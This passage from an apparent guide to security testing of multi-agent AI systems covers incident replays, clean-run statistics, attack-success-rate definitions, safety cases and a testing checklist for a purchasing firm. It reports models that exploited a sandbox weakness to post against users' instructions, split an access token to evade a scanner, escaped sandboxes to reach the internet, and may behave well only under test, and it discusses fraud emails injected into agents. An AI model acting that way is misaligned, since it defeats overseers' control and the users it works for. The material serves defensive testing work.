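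A single overall score would hide all this, including any loss of cooperation between the agents caused by the defences (a "security tax"). Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computing, and that no type of defence does well on scale, resistance to attack, overhead and coverage at once.

Recovery needs a separate experiment because there is nothing to repair when the defences succeed. The tester plants a false account number in the shared memory, lets the agents copy it for a few days and then alerts the investigators, who should not know in advance where the copies are. The tester measures how long it takes until purchasing works correctly again, what share of the copies the investigators find and how much legitimate work they lose.

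### Replaying incidents

Real incidents make good tests because they include mistakes that test designers had not thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that works on its own for long periods. Users had told it to post some results only to Slack, but the instructions of the public project it was working on said to post to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked an attempt because it contained an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token.

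OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that examines a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. The company published no counts, and the results don't separate the monitor's contribution from the training's.

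OpenAI also warns that a model in a replay may not repeat what it did the first time. If nothing harmful happens in a replay, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have attempted the bad action. The tester should run each situation many times, with and without the safeguards, and compare how often the model attempts the bad action and how often the attempt succeeds.

The alternative is to feed a recording of the original actions to the new monitor. This keeps the behaviour identical every time, but it can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the original break-in.

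This is encouraging about detection, but OpenAI designed the monitor after studying the incident, so the incident is not a fair test of how the monitor will handle future ones. A recording also cannot show that people would have acted on an alert, and in June the staff who received a real one let the evaluation continue. A September incident gives better evidence on both points. When a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks, audits of its internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people or models play the attacker (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

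The purchasing firm can use both methods. It should rerun its agents on the fraudulent email after every important change, and run any new monitor on its old logs. It should also keep a few incidents, perhaps from other firms, away from the people who tune the monitor, so that it can test the monitor on incidents they haven't seen.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the firm sends 300 fraudulent emails through its finished system and no money goes astray. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

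$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 test runs produce no successful fraud, the tester can conclude only that the success rate is probably below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% a tester would still see 300 clean runs about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 clean runs.

The runs are often less independent than they look. If the 300 emails are 30 emails sent ten times each, and each email always produces the same result, the tester has only 30 separate observations, and the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and that success under given conditions differs from consistent success over repeated trials. So the tester should vary the story, style and timing of the test emails, and repeat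 some of them to see how much the results vary.

The guarantee is even weaker against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defences and changes the attack to suit them. The 1% applies to emails like those in the test, which an attacker has no reason to imitate. The MESA experiments showed how much an attacker gains from knowing which channels the defender protects. Even an attacker who can't improve can keep trying, and at a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works.

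The agent itself may adapt to the defences, as OpenAI's model did when it cut a token in two. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now has its strongest models continuously attack its training environment. They try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A small firm can't match that, but it can give a skilled tester a full description of its defences and a week to get past them. If the tester fails, the firm still won't know what percentage of attacks its defences stop, but it will have better evidence of how they handle a determined attacker than it would get from testing a thousand more copies of old emails.

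### Why attack success rates can't be ranked

Choosing the defence with the lowest published attack success rate is no substitute for this testing, because published rates count different events. Of the 44 works in the audit, 13 calculate such a rate, and they don't all count the same thing. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in 200 messages over ten runs of a five-agent system. If agents follow 24 of those instructions, 20 of the 50 agents do something wrong, and three of the ten runs end in a false payment, then the same attack has a success rate of 12% per message, 40% per agent and 30% per run.

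Two per-run rates can also differ in what counts as success, how many attempts the attacker gets and which attacks the researchers left out. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare, rank or combine the figures only when these definitions match. They want researchers to name the unit, as in "per-run attack success rate", and to record the model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the software that judged the outcome. In the audit, 32 works named the models they used, and only 18 gave an exact number of agents.

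Even a well-defined rate can hide where an attack stops. Consider two systems that each pay out on four of 100 fraudulent emails.

| Out of 100 fraudulent emails | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the shared memory as fact | 80 | 8 |
| Lead to an order | 70 | 6 |
| End in a payment | 4 | 4 |

System A depends almost entirely on its last check. If that check breaks, losses could rise from 4 emails in 100 to 70, while in system B they would rise to 6. The firm can find this out before anything breaks by measuring each stage.

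The audit also found that only 16 of the 44 works evaluate a defence along with an attack. Shahriar and colleagues likewise found few benchmarks for communication between agents. In 42 of the 44 works, the agents stay the same throughout a run, and the other two allow an agent to start new ones only in a limited way and under one administrator. Fixed membership is a fair approximation for the purchasing firm's own three agents, but published results are much less useful for predicting what will happen in the marketplace, where suppliers' agents come and go. Yang and colleagues call for tests that use separately managed agents and follow an agent from discovery and admission to removal.

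### Safety cases

To reach a decision from test results, someone has to argue from them that the system is safe enough, and a safety case puts that argument in writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers took an interest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

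For the purchasing firm, the main claim might be that outsiders can't make the agents pay an account that no employee has approved. This rests on three smaller claims: every payment goes through the payment service, the service takes account numbers only from the register, and only employees can change the register. Tests provide the evidence for each of these, and the argument has to include reasons why the three together are enough. It also has to cover events that would defeat several at once, such as the theft of a password that opens both the register and the payment service. A separate claim, that the firm can't lose more than $10,000 a day, covers the possibility that the rest of the argument is wrong.

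*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of ability brings its own complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

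According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could touch, such as an internet cache. They should keep transcripts where nobody can alter them, and connect the monitor to an alert that reaches a person on call and automatically pauses the run. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested. This affects how much evidence a clean run provides, since an agent that behaves well only under test would still produce 300 clean runs.

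The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training and, as access widens, more on the model's own alignment and system-level controls. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the September proposals would be enough, but thought developers who fully carried them out would be far ahead of current practice.

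The people who want to run a system usually write its safety case, so they can choose favourable tests and leave out awkward ones. A reviewer who gains nothing from approval should therefore be able to read the raw results, ask for new tests and record objections in the safety case.

### A checklist for the purchasing firm

The firm should agree on its acceptance criteria before it sees any results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The limits below are examples, and a firm with larger payments would need stricter ones.

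| What the assessor asks | How to test it | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents pay without the payment service? | Try every account and credential they can reach | Every attempt fails |
| Does dividing the work add risk? | Send the same emails to one agent and to three | No more harm with three, or a defence that covers the difference |
| Which connections carry a fraud? | Cut direct messages, then shared memory, then both | A working check on every connection that carries harm |
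| Do the main defences overlap? | Run the two-by-two test with 400 runs of each version | Harm no higher than multiplication predicts, or a written reason to accept the overlap |
| Can an email redirect money? | Send 300 different frauds, some with a three-week delay | No payment to a false account |
| Can an approved supplier invent a shortage? | Send 300 false claims from real suppliers | No order above the fixed quantity limit without a person's approval |
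| What can an informed attacker do? | Give a skilled tester all the documents and a week | Losses below $10,000 a day, even if the tester gets through |
| What do honest suppliers notice? | Run 1,000 past orders with payments switched off | At most 2% wrongly stopped, with an average delay below 15 minutes |
| Does an alarm lead to action? | Raise one on a Friday evening without warning | The payment waits, and a person responds within an hour |
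| Can the firm recover? | Plant a false note and let the agents copy it | All copies gone within a day, and the same email fails afterwards |

The firm controls all three agents, so it can run all these tests itself. But it can't cut connections inside a supplier's system, so for orders placed through the marketplace it needs either a joint exercise with the supplier or limits that hold whatever the supplier's agent does.

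Approval should also lapse whenever a change to the system invalidates an assumption behind the test results, and the assessor should then repeat every test that relied on that assumption. If the firm has kept the model version, settings, stock figures and scoring rules from the original tests, it can tell whether a different result comes from the change to the system or from a difference in the test.
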